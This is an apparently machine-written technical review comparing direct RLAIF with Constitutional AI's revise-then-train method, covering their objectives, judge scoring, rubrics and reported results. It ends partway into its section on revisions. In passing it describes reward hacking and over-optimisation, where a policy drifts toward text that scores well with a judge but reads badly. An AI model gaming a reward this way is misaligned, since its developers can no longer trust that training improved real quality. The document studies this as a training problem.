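# Direct RLAIF and Constitutional AI's Revise-then-Train Method Compared: Results, Causes and Costs

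## The two methods and why they are hard to compare

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements that another language model makes about its answers. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use RLAIF to make the model more helpful or less willing to assist with harm. It was developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid workers compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers can also use AI feedback without reinforcement learning, by having a model correct an answer and then training a model to imitate the correction.

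In direct RLAIF, which researchers at Google introduced, a language model prompted to act as a judge scores each of another model's answers, and training raises those scores. In revise-then-train, which Anthropic published as the first stage of Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. The rewrites then become training examples.

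### One prompt, followed through both

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) illustrates revise-then-train with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app. It then follows a prewritten instruction to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the idea for the same two reasons. Training uses the user's question and the rewritten answer, but not the critique.

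Under direct RLAIF, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues describe it in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), the same question and the same first answer would go to a judge with a request for a score from 1 to 10. Suppose the judge gives it a 4. (The number is invented, since they never tried direct RLAIF on harmful requests.) Their judge score is in fact a little finer than a whole number. They read off the probability $P(i \mid y, x)$ that the judge assigns to each score $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and take the weighted average

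$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a 4 becomes about −0.33.

The judge gives the model in training one number for the whole answer, which doesn't show which sentence lowered the score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the information this loses. A critique that calls an answer redundant but correct and one that calls an answer compact but full of typos may both become a score of 0.8. The reviser instead gives the model a complete text to imitate word for word. But the rewrite doesn't show how much better it is than the original, or whether it is better at all, and training copies a poor rewrite as faithfully as a good one.

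### How each signal changes the model

The policy is the model in training. Formally it is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce given answers token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a target answer of $T$ tokens the loss is

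$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the policy gives each token a high probability in light of the tokens before it. In the example, $x$ is the wifi question and $y$ is the rewritten answer.

Reinforcement learning has no target text. The policy writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded answers more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Lee and colleagues maximise

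$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ (1-\beta)\, r(y \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, which in direct RLAIF is the judge score. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting point, and it discourages the policy from drifting towards odd text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. They set $\beta$ to 0.05.

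Most recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of answers, scores them all, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{d},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's own reward, $m$ is the average reward in the group and $d$ is the standard deviation.

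If four answers to the wifi question score 4, 6, 7 and 3, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 1.6, so the advantages are roughly −0.6, 0.6, 1.3 and −1.3. The answer that scored 4 becomes less likely because the other answers scored higher on average, but the same score would have made it more likely if they had scored lower on average. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), that division contributes to a bias in the optimisation.

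GRPO scores on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy. Answers from any other source are off-policy. Bai and colleagues' revisions were far off-policy because an assistant already trained for helpfulness with RLHF wrote both the answers and the revisions, while the model that learned from them had only been pretrained.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that both updates follow the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ multiplied by a weight. In reinforcement learning, $y$ is the policy's own attempt and the weight is its advantage, which can be negative. In fine-tuning on revisions, $y$ is a second attempt written in response to feedback, and the weight is 1 if the revision passes a correctness test and 0 if it fails. Bai and colleagues trained on the revisions from every step, which is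 equivalent to giving each revision a weight of 1. Switching methods therefore changes both the source of the text and the weighting, and either could cause a difference in the outcome.

### What "RLAIF" and "Constitutional AI" refer to

Constitutional AI as published has two stages. The supervised stage is revise-then-train, and the model it produces is SL-CAI. In the stage after that, SL-CAI writes two answers to each prompt and another model picks the less harmful one under a principle from the constitution. Those choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model), a separate network that learns to give any single answer a score $r_\phi$. With $\Delta$ as the preferred answer's $r_\phi$ minus the rejected answer's, the usual loss for one pair is

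$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big),$$

which falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then pushes SL-CAI towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and the result is RL-CAI. Half of Constitutional AI is thus itself RLAIF, of the older kind with a trained reward model.

Direct RLAIF drops the reward model. Lee and colleagues' main reason is that a reward model becomes stale during training. It learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, and the policy's new answers resemble those less as training changes the policy.

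| Name | What the AI supplies | How the policy learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF | A judge score for each new answer | Reinforcement learning on the judge scores |
| Reward-model RLAIF | Choices between two answers | The choices train a reward model, whose scores drive reinforcement learning |
| SL-CAI | Critiques and rewrites | Supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites |
| RL-CAI | Choices between two SL-CAI answers | Reward-model RLAIF, starting from SL-CAI |

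The literature uses the names "RLAIF" and "Constitutional AI" loosely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains Constitutional AI in terms of its AI rankings, while *AMBEDKAR* (2025) presents it as a critique-and-revision loop that replaces reward modelling. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) treats critique and revision as part of the original RLAIF pipeline. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "RLAIF" to mean asking a language model for the reward directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) defines RLAIF as replacing the reward model with a judge, but also includes Anthropic's method, which trains a reward model. A claim that RLAIF beats Constitutional AI, or the reverse, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage the writer means. The clean comparison is between using a judge's scores directly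 as the reward and using Constitutional AI's supervised stage alone.

### The missing experiment

Neither founding paper compared the two methods. Lee and colleagues tried direct RLAIF on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue, where human raters preferred it to a supervised baseline. They did not train a model on revisions, and they tested harmlessness only for RLAIF with a reward model. Bai and colleagues tested revisions for harmlessness but did not train a model directly on judge scores.

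As of December 2026, no later study appears to have trained one starting model both ways, on the same prompts, with the same model as judge and reviser. The closest experiment is in *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used a training set of about 4,000 maths problems. In one arm, a model was fine-tuned on answers it had rewritten after a step-by-step critique. In another, the same model was trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 32.04% to 35.21% with the rewrites and to 41.18% with GRPO. The stronger Qwen3-8B rose from 53.23% to 59.45% with the rewrites and to 63.75% with GRPO.

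Reinforcement learning clearly did better there, but the result transfers poorly to constitutional training. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, which is a much more objective measure than a judge's opinion of a refusal. The fine-tuning arm also benefited from checking answers, because it kept only the correct rewrites. No such check exists for most of what a constitution covers.

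Song and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for creative writing, where a judge does the scoring. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they trained, started at 4.20 on LitBench, a story-writing benchmark that they report on a scale of 1 to 10. It reached 6.83 with ordinary GRPO and 8.80 after training on its own second attempts, which it wrote after seeing a larger model's critique. But this training weighted each second attempt by how far its reward exceeded the average for first attempts, so it used both revisions and scores. They also tried a simpler variant that imitated only the correct second attempts. It did worse than the weighted version on logic puzzles and maths, and they didn't test it on stories.

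Other recent work either combines parts of the two methods or compares something else. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) starts GRPO from a supervised checkpoint and rewards the model when a judge prefers its revised answer to its first draft. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) further trains models that have already finished a round of reinforcement learning under a constitution. A constitution judge scores responses to some prompts and a helpfulness judge scores responses to the others, so the paper compares one judge's reward with the other's.

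*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) comes close to the ideal design, though it involves neither revisions nor a language-model judge. It compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own answers that pass a check, using one base model, one family of synthetic tasks and three random seeds per arm. GRPO finished 10.9 percentage points ahead on a curated set of prompts. When the fine-tuning arm sampled fresh answers from the current policy over three rounds, the gap shrank by 3.2 points, or about 30%, so old data accounted for only part of it. A fair test of revise-then-train would need a similar extra arm, because Bai and colleagues produced their revisions once, before training began.

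### What else differs between the studies

Without a study that tests both methods side by side, we can only compare the gain in one study with the gain in another, and the studies differ in at least five ways besides the method.

The most obvious difference is the task. Summaries differ in quality by degrees, which suits a ten-point scale. Harmlessness may suit it less. Lee and colleagues found so many answers equally safe that they stopped ranking them and had raters mark each one as harmless or harmful.

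The strength of the judge can outweigh every other factor. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran GRPO directly on scores from a strong judge and then from a weak one. When Qwen3-8B was trained to write short stories, the strong judge was Claude Opus 4.1 and the weak judge was Qwen3-8B itself. The weak judge produced 8% of the strong judge's gain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong judge, the weak judge produced 39% of the gain. The strong judges also scored the final results, which biases these numbers in their favour, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size.

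Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, as the judge for direct RLAIF. When choosing between pairs of summaries, it agreed with human raters 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large version of PaLM 2. The form of the question also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that verdicts comparing each answer with a fixed reference worked better as rewards than single scores, which fell within about a quarter of the available range for each group of answers. Revisions are also limited by the ability of the model that writes them.

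The starting models also differed, which makes the gains from the two methods harder to compare. Lee and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, whereas SL-CAI began from a pretrained model of up to 52 billion parameters. In the Beam project, better supervised training raised the implied win rate against a reference model from roughly 24% to 37% before any reinforcement learning. The supervised checkpoint also determined how fast reinforcement learning progressed.

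The two studies also used different amounts of data. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with four revisions for each, and added two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts. They trained on this data once. Lee and colleagues used about 117,000 Reddit posts to train summarization and a little over 40,000 conversations to train helpful dialogue. They went through their prompts eight times, and the policy generated new answers on each pass.

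Finally, the two papers report different metrics, and their evaluators had different instructions. Lee and colleagues report win rates, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer, so 50% means a tie. Bai and colleagues report Elo scores, which combine many pairwise results into a single scale, as in chess. They had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with the models and told them to choose answers that gave an explanation over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues suspect that this instruction alone made the harmlessness gap between two of their RLHF models smaller than in their earlier work. It probably favoured SL-CAI too, because the revisions were rarely evasive.

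### Three positions

This evidence is loose enough to allow three positions. One is that training on scores works better, because a policy learns more from scores on its own current answers than from copying someone else's. People who hold this view usually start from Lee and colleagues' results. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that reasoning models were safer after reinforcement learning than after SFT on STAR-1, a curated safety dataset. This comparison is again indirect, because the examples in STAR-1 were not revisions of the policy's own answers.

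Another view is that revisions are enough, because models improve by training on good text from a capable writer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a finding consistent with this view, that plain SFT on a stronger teacher model's answers could outperform the full RLAIF pipeline.

Researchers who combine the two methods train on revisions first and then apply reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues built Constitutional AI this way. They said the supervised stage was mainly meant to shift the model's answers easily, so that the model has less exploring to do during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) follows the same order, but fine-tunes a model on reasoning that refers to written safety specifications instead of on revisions. It then applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that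 has access to those specifications.

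## The case for training on judge scores

It is often easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and direct RLAIF relies on this difference. If a judge can recognise better answers, a policy can learn to write them by sampling many answers and reinforcing those that score well. The main evidence comes from experiments by Lee and colleagues, and more recent work replaces their single score with a checklist of criteria.

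### From a judge's score to a weight update

The policy first writes an answer, which the judge then scores. For summaries, Lee and colleagues told the judge to act as an expert rater and give a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). They then included the Reddit post and the summary, and ended the prompt with "SCORE:" so that the judge's next token should be a number. For dialogue, they asked the judge about helpfulness and honesty together.

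The judge never has to write the number, because $s$ is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives to each. Suppose the judge gives a summary a probability of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8. Then

$$s = 6(0.2) + 7(0.5) + 8(0.3) = 7.1.$$

With a linear rescaling, the reward is $(7.1 - 5.5)/4.5$, or about 0.36. A slightly better summary might get probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same three scores, which gives an expected score of 7.3 and a reward of 0.40. If the judge output only its most likely score, both summaries would get a 7, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them.

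The reward then goes into REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that is simpler than the more common PPO (proximal policy optimisation). REINFORCE treats an answer as a series of choices, one per token. Only the last token earns a reward, the judge score $R$, and every earlier token shares in it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big(R - V_\psi(x, y_{<t})\big).$$

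Here $V_\psi$ is the baseline, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. If it predicts 0.20 at some token and the finished summary gets a reward of 0.36, the update makes that token more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.16. If it had predicted 0.50, the update would have made the token less likely. GRPO's baseline is the average score of other answers to the same prompt, so it needs no second network.

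With the KL penalty weighted at 0.05, an average reward of 0.36 contributes about 0.34 to the training objective. The policy would have to diverge from its starting point by nearly 7 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per answer before the penalty cancelled that reward, so it has a lot of room to change.

Lee and colleagues also used more than the reward to pick the final model. They took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare the checkpoints' answers with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

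### What Lee and colleagues found

Lee and colleagues used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both direct RLAIF experiments to save compute. For summaries, the policy started from a PaLM 2 XS that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. This model was also the SFT baseline. Three raters ranked the models' summaries for each item, without ties.

Raters preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline 74% of the time. Some of this advantage came from length, since reinforcement learning tended to produce longer summaries and raters often favour those. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. For summaries of equal length, it predicted that raters would prefer direct RLAIF 65% of the time. The researchers describe the correction as imperfect because it assumes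 that the regression has captured how length affects preference.

| Training method (summaries) | Source of feedback | Win rate over SFT | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 65% |
| Reward-model RLAIF | PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Reward-model RLAIF | PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF | Human raters | 73% | 61% |

In side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred direct RLAIF's summaries over those from reward-model RLAIF with the same small judge 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction. Direct RLAIF also did about as well against the baseline as human feedback did, though nobody compared the two side by side. Small differences between the rows mean little, since RLHF's corrected win rate over SFT was 67% instead of 61% in another round of ratings.

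On helpful dialogue, raters preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues don't report a length-corrected figure for this result, but length probably explains little of the preference, since correcting for it lowered reward-model RLAIF's win rate on the same task only from 63% to 61%.

In the dialogue experiment, the judge, the baseline and the starting policy were all the same checkpoint. The policy therefore improved by training on scores from a frozen copy of itself, without knowledge from a stronger model. The model could evidently recognise a helpful answer more reliably than it could produce one.

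### Why direct scoring might work better

Supporters of direct RLAIF argue that the judge doesn't go stale as a reward model does, because it never learned from the policy's early answers in the first place. Developers can instead retrain the reward model as they go, but this takes time and may not be enough. Ye and Benton trained a model to predict only a stronger judge's scores and updated it during training. Each update did bring its scores back into line with the judge's, but the policy over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. (A policy can over-optimise against a frozen judge too.)

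Another argument is that a reward model copies the judge imperfectly, so using the judge itself avoids the copying errors. The accuracy figures in Lee and colleagues support this for a large judge but not for a small one. The large PaLM 2 agreed with human raters on 78.0% of pairs of summaries, and a reward model trained on its choices agreed on 74.2%. For PaLM 2 XS, the judge agreed on 62.7% and the reward model on 66.4%. The judges were tested on a different and easier set of pairs, which included only those on which the human raters were confident. Training on tens of thousands of noisy choices may have averaged out some of the noise.

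This makes it harder to say why direct RLAIF won the 60–40 comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that both staleness and the loss from copying contributed, and they say that the two runs differed only in the reward function. But changing the reward function also changed the judge's task, from choosing between two summaries in the older method to rating one at a time in direct RLAIF.

The form of the question put to the judge can matter a great deal. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), a separate group, trained Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning with either a reward model or a judge. Their judges compared the policy's answer with a good answer from the dataset, and the reward was the probability that the judge chose the policy's answer. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older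 OpenAI model, the policy trained with the reward model won 33.5% of comparisons, while those trained with judges won between 26.2% and 29.6%.

Those judges were slightly more accurate than the reward model at picking the answer humans preferred, so accuracy can't explain the result. The researchers' explanation is that the probability of choosing an answer doesn't measure how good the answer is. Asking for a rating may avoid this problem, but the result shows that removing the reward model isn't an improvement in itself.

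The argument from exploration has better support. Reinforcement learning lets the policy find answers that nobody has written, whereas SFT trains it to copy existing ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the value of fresh answers while keeping the judge and the loss the same. The trained model won 44.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when the judge compared pairs of answers from the current policy, and 32.0% when the pairs came from the initial policy. Their loss learns from preference pairs, so this is evidence for on-policy data in general and not for scores in particular. Exploration is also limited because the policy must sometimes produce a good answer before the judge can reward it.

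### How a weak judge gave a useful reward

PaLM 2 XS matched the human choice on only 62.7% of pairs, a poor result given that guessing would match on 50%. It is therefore surprising that raters so clearly preferred a policy trained on its scores.

Part of the answer is that the labelling test measured a different skill, comparing two summaries rather than rating one. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The large PaLM 2 did this in only 18%. They averaged the probabilities from the two orders, but this leaves little useful signal when a judge responds mostly to position. If PaLM 2 XS did no better than chance on those pairs, its overall accuracy of 62.7% would imply about 79% on the rest. This rough estimate suggests that it was better at judging summaries than its overall accuracy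 implies, and order cannot affect its rating of a single summary.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, had ten judges from several developers score two answers separately and also choose between them. They compared how often the higher-scored answer and the chosen answer matched human preferences. Scoring did better in every comparison they report, but the gain varied a lot. On summaries, it raised agreement with humans from 61.0% to 61.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 67.4% to 74.9% for Gemma-2-9B. Their method probably exaggerates the gap, because it averages the judge's accuracy over the two orders in which the answers were shown, whereas Lee and colleagues combined the two verdicts into one.

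Using a small judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict can also make it more accurate. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on whether an answer met a given criterion, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. On a general test set, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts were 51.8% accurate, and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" raised this to 76.6%. On science questions, the same change hardly helped that model but did help the 4-billion-parameter one.

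A simple classifier that used the smaller model's internal activations did better still, at 87.5% on the general set. As a reward for GRPO on science questions, it raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge. However, the classifier was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, which makes it a small reward model. The best way to use a weak judge may therefore be to train a small reward model on its activations, a step that direct RLAIF is meant to avoid.

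Repetition also helps. Lee and colleagues' judge scored more than 900,000 summaries during training. Over that many scores, random errors mostly cancel out, so even a slight tendency to score better summaries higher can have a large effect. The policy also learns the judge's systematic errors, which don't cancel out.

Finally, how often a reward agrees with humans on pairs does not reliably predict how useful the reward will be. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from different prompts. One was 77.9% accurate and the other 74.2%, yet raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time.

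### From a single score to a rubric

A judge asked only for a score from 1 to 10 has to decide what makes an answer good. Since 2025, many researchers have instead given the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) relates rubrics to Constitutional AI by treating a constitution as a probability distribution over criteria that might apply to any prompt, and a rubric as a draw from that distribution once the prompt is known.

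Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with a reference answer as a guide. In the simplest version of their method, the judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

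One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one about a common pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, shows the arithmetic and uses the patient's data, but then recommends the full dose at once. It would meet one essential and two important criteria, for a reward of $2.4/5.3$, or about 0.45. A judge with no rubric would have to spot the dangerous dose by itself, even though the rest of the working is correct.

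In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. It is essentially direct RLAIF with a more informative prompt.

The paper includes both baselines that matter here: a judge that gives a single score without a rubric, and an SFT model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for every GRPO run.

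| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, single score | 23.9% |
| GRPO, single score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| GRPO, rubric by human experts | 34.8% |
| GRPO, rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the single-score judge beat SFT on expert answers by 3.5 percentage points, and the best rubric added another 12. The rubric's format explains only part of that gain, because showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric added 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference added 8.1. Expert knowledge and an explicit checklist each seem to help, and the best result used both.

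HealthBench may overstate how good these models are, because it grades answers against rubrics and the training rewarded them for satisfying rubrics. But the rubric-trained model also beat the single-score model on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by about 7% in relative terms. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as accuracy and concision, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. A constitution may therefore work poorly as the judge's only guide, since its principles are general by design.

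Rubrics can also compensate for a weak judge. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose less, from 25.3% to 27.9%. The pattern isn't regular, however, because a rubric added almost nothing with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

In work from 2026, the method still helped newer models, although some gains were small. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training with rubric scores from a Gemini 3 model raised the average score on 81 prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The answers became a third shorter, so length can't explain the gain. But the researchers used those same 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive.

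*Rubricon* (2026) offers firmer evidence that rubric quality matters. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench prompts with rubrics from different generators, then scored the trained models' answers to 500 held-out prompts against physicians' criteria. Its own rubrics gave a final advantage of 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427). The advantage remained when GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, so it didn't depend on a single judge.

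### Judge scores without reinforcement learning

Judge scores don't have to feed a reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct Advantage Regression, the method that He and colleagues propose, uses them to weight ordinary SFT. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one, and the policy then trains on all four with the weight

$$w = \min\big\{20,\ \rho^{\lambda}\, e^{A/\tau}\big\}.$$

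$A$ is the answer's normalised advantage over the average of the four. The ratio $\rho$ is the answer's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current policy, which reduces the weight of answers that are unlikely under the starting model. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to these two models, and $\lambda$ is the starting model's share of that constraint.

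In the main experiments $\tau$ was 0.05, so the exponential equals $e^{20A}$. Leaving the ratio aside, an answer with an advantage of 0.15 gets the maximum weight of 20, while one with an advantage of −0.15 gets about 0.05. The policy therefore learns mainly by imitating its own above-average answers.

This worked at least as well as reinforcement learning. He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on scores from Qwen2-72B-Instruct and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results with the starting model. On helpful dialogue, their method won 92.7% of comparisons. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that takes its baseline from the other answers in the group, won 88.3%, as did plain SFT on the highest-scoring of four answers. On harmless dialogue, all three won between 84% and 86%.

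On summaries, both forms of SFT had win rates of about 98%, compared with 80% for RLOO, but the SFT summaries were much longer. Those from the best-of-four version averaged 409 characters, compared with 162 for RLOO, and the researchers regard this as over-optimisation.

If a policy can do as well by copying the best of its own fresh answers as it does with reinforcement learning, much of direct RLAIF's benefit must come from having a judge score on-policy answers, rather than from the algorithm.

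### A failure on ethical questions

Direct RLAIF doesn't always work. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) tried it on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios with human labels in five categories. Using Flan-T5-XL, an older and fairly small Google model, as the policy, they compared SFT with two kinds of RLAIF. Direct RLAIF used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS as the judge, and reward-model RLAIF used a 410-million-parameter network trained on Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences.

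Neither form of RLAIF did much better than the original model. On virtue ethics, accuracy was 55.5% before training, 78.6% after SFT, 56.6% with direct rewards and 56.4% with the reward model. On commonsense morality, SFT reached 62.7%, and both RLAIF models stayed within a percentage point of the original 52.0%. SFT's most impressive result, 96.9% on utilitarianism, is misleading because the order of the options in that dataset reveals the answer. SFT beat both RLAIF models except on deontology, where it scored slightly below the original model and they scored slightly above it.

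The direct rewards had no clear advantage over the reward model either, with higher accuracy in two categories and lower accuracy in three. (The paper's text counts justice as a win for direct RLAIF, but its figures show 57.0% for direct RLAIF and 59.5% for the reward model.) The two methods also used different judges, so even a clear win would be weak evidence that one method is better.

The researchers attribute the failure to a policy too weak to learn from the feedback, and to rewards that stayed between 0.0 and 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale even for good answers. Low rewards alone shouldn't cause it, because the baseline in reinforcement learning subtracts the reward that all answers share. Rewards that were nearly the same for good and bad answers would explain it better. It's also unclear whether the direct run started from the fine-tuned model, since the paper assigns all the training data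 for that run to reinforcement learning.

More importantly, SFT used the human labels that the test also used, while the rewards reflected how well a model justified its choice. A judge may reward a wrong moral verdict if the justification is well argued. The study is therefore weak evidence against direct RLAIF in general, but it shows that SFT can be far better when correct targets exist and the policy is weak.

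### The objection that the baseline was too weak

Critics can fairly object that beating an SFT baseline is no evidence that a method would beat SFT on revised answers. A model that imitates mediocre text will be mediocre, and almost any further training might improve it.

This objection largely holds for Lee and colleagues' results. Their summarisation baseline imitated summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the reward-model RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' 79% of the time. The targets were evidently poor, and a capable model could probably have improved many of them by revision. The baseline for helpful dialogue had no task-specific fine-tuning. The results show that training on judge scores can improve a model, but not that it works better than training on good targets.

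The SFT baseline in Gunjal and colleagues is stronger because it was trained to imitate expert answers, and training on a single judge score still slightly outperformed it. But expert answers can be hard for a small model to imitate when its own answers look very different, so training on revisions closer to what the model would write might still give better results.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test. It used the same base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and the same kind of rubrics for both SFT and reinforcement learning. For SFT, several models answered each prompt, a judge scored the answers against the rubric, and the policy trained on the highest-scoring answer if it passed a threshold. This gave about 30,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, the reward was the rubric score of the policy's own answers.

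Reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT in 17 of the 18 comparisons, which covered nine benchmarks and two model sizes. With the 14-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the HealthBench score from 22.8 to 44.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.2. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, the scores were 5.2 before training, 34.9 after SFT and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The gap was much smaller on WritingBench, where the scores were 72.3 after SFT and 76.3 after reinforcement learning.

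This is better evidence for judge scores than anything in Lee and colleagues' paper, because the SFT targets had to meet the same standard used to set the rewards. But the comparison was uneven, because Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately for each of five domains and compared the five specialised models with one general SFT model. The SFT answers also came from other models, whose strength could explain whatever SFT achieved.

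*Writer-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on rubric scores can improve a writing model even after SFT on selected answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. A model trained on good answers can therefore still learn from a judge's scores.

Reinforcement learning lost only one comparison in *RubricHub*, and it was also about writing. On a creative-writing benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.9 after SFT and 62.9 after reinforcement learning. In both studies, the SFT examples were answers that a judge had selected, not ones that a model had revised. Selection can only find the best answer the models wrote, whereas a reviser can keep the good parts of an answer and repair the rest.

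## The case for training on revised answers

The argument for revise-then-train depends on two claims: that a model can improve an answer it has already written, and that a model trained on the improved answers will write better first answers. Bai and colleagues found support for both. Later experiments show that the first claim fails on many tasks and holds best in conditions much like those of Constitutional AI.

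### From a harmful answer to a training example

In the wifi example, the first answer recommends a hacking app because it comes from a model that Bai and colleagues had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They then randomly draw one of 16 principles, each with an instruction to criticise the last answer and another to rewrite it. Many of the principles, including the one used here, cover harm in general, while others target a specific kind. The model writes a critique, then rewrites the answer with the critique still in its context.

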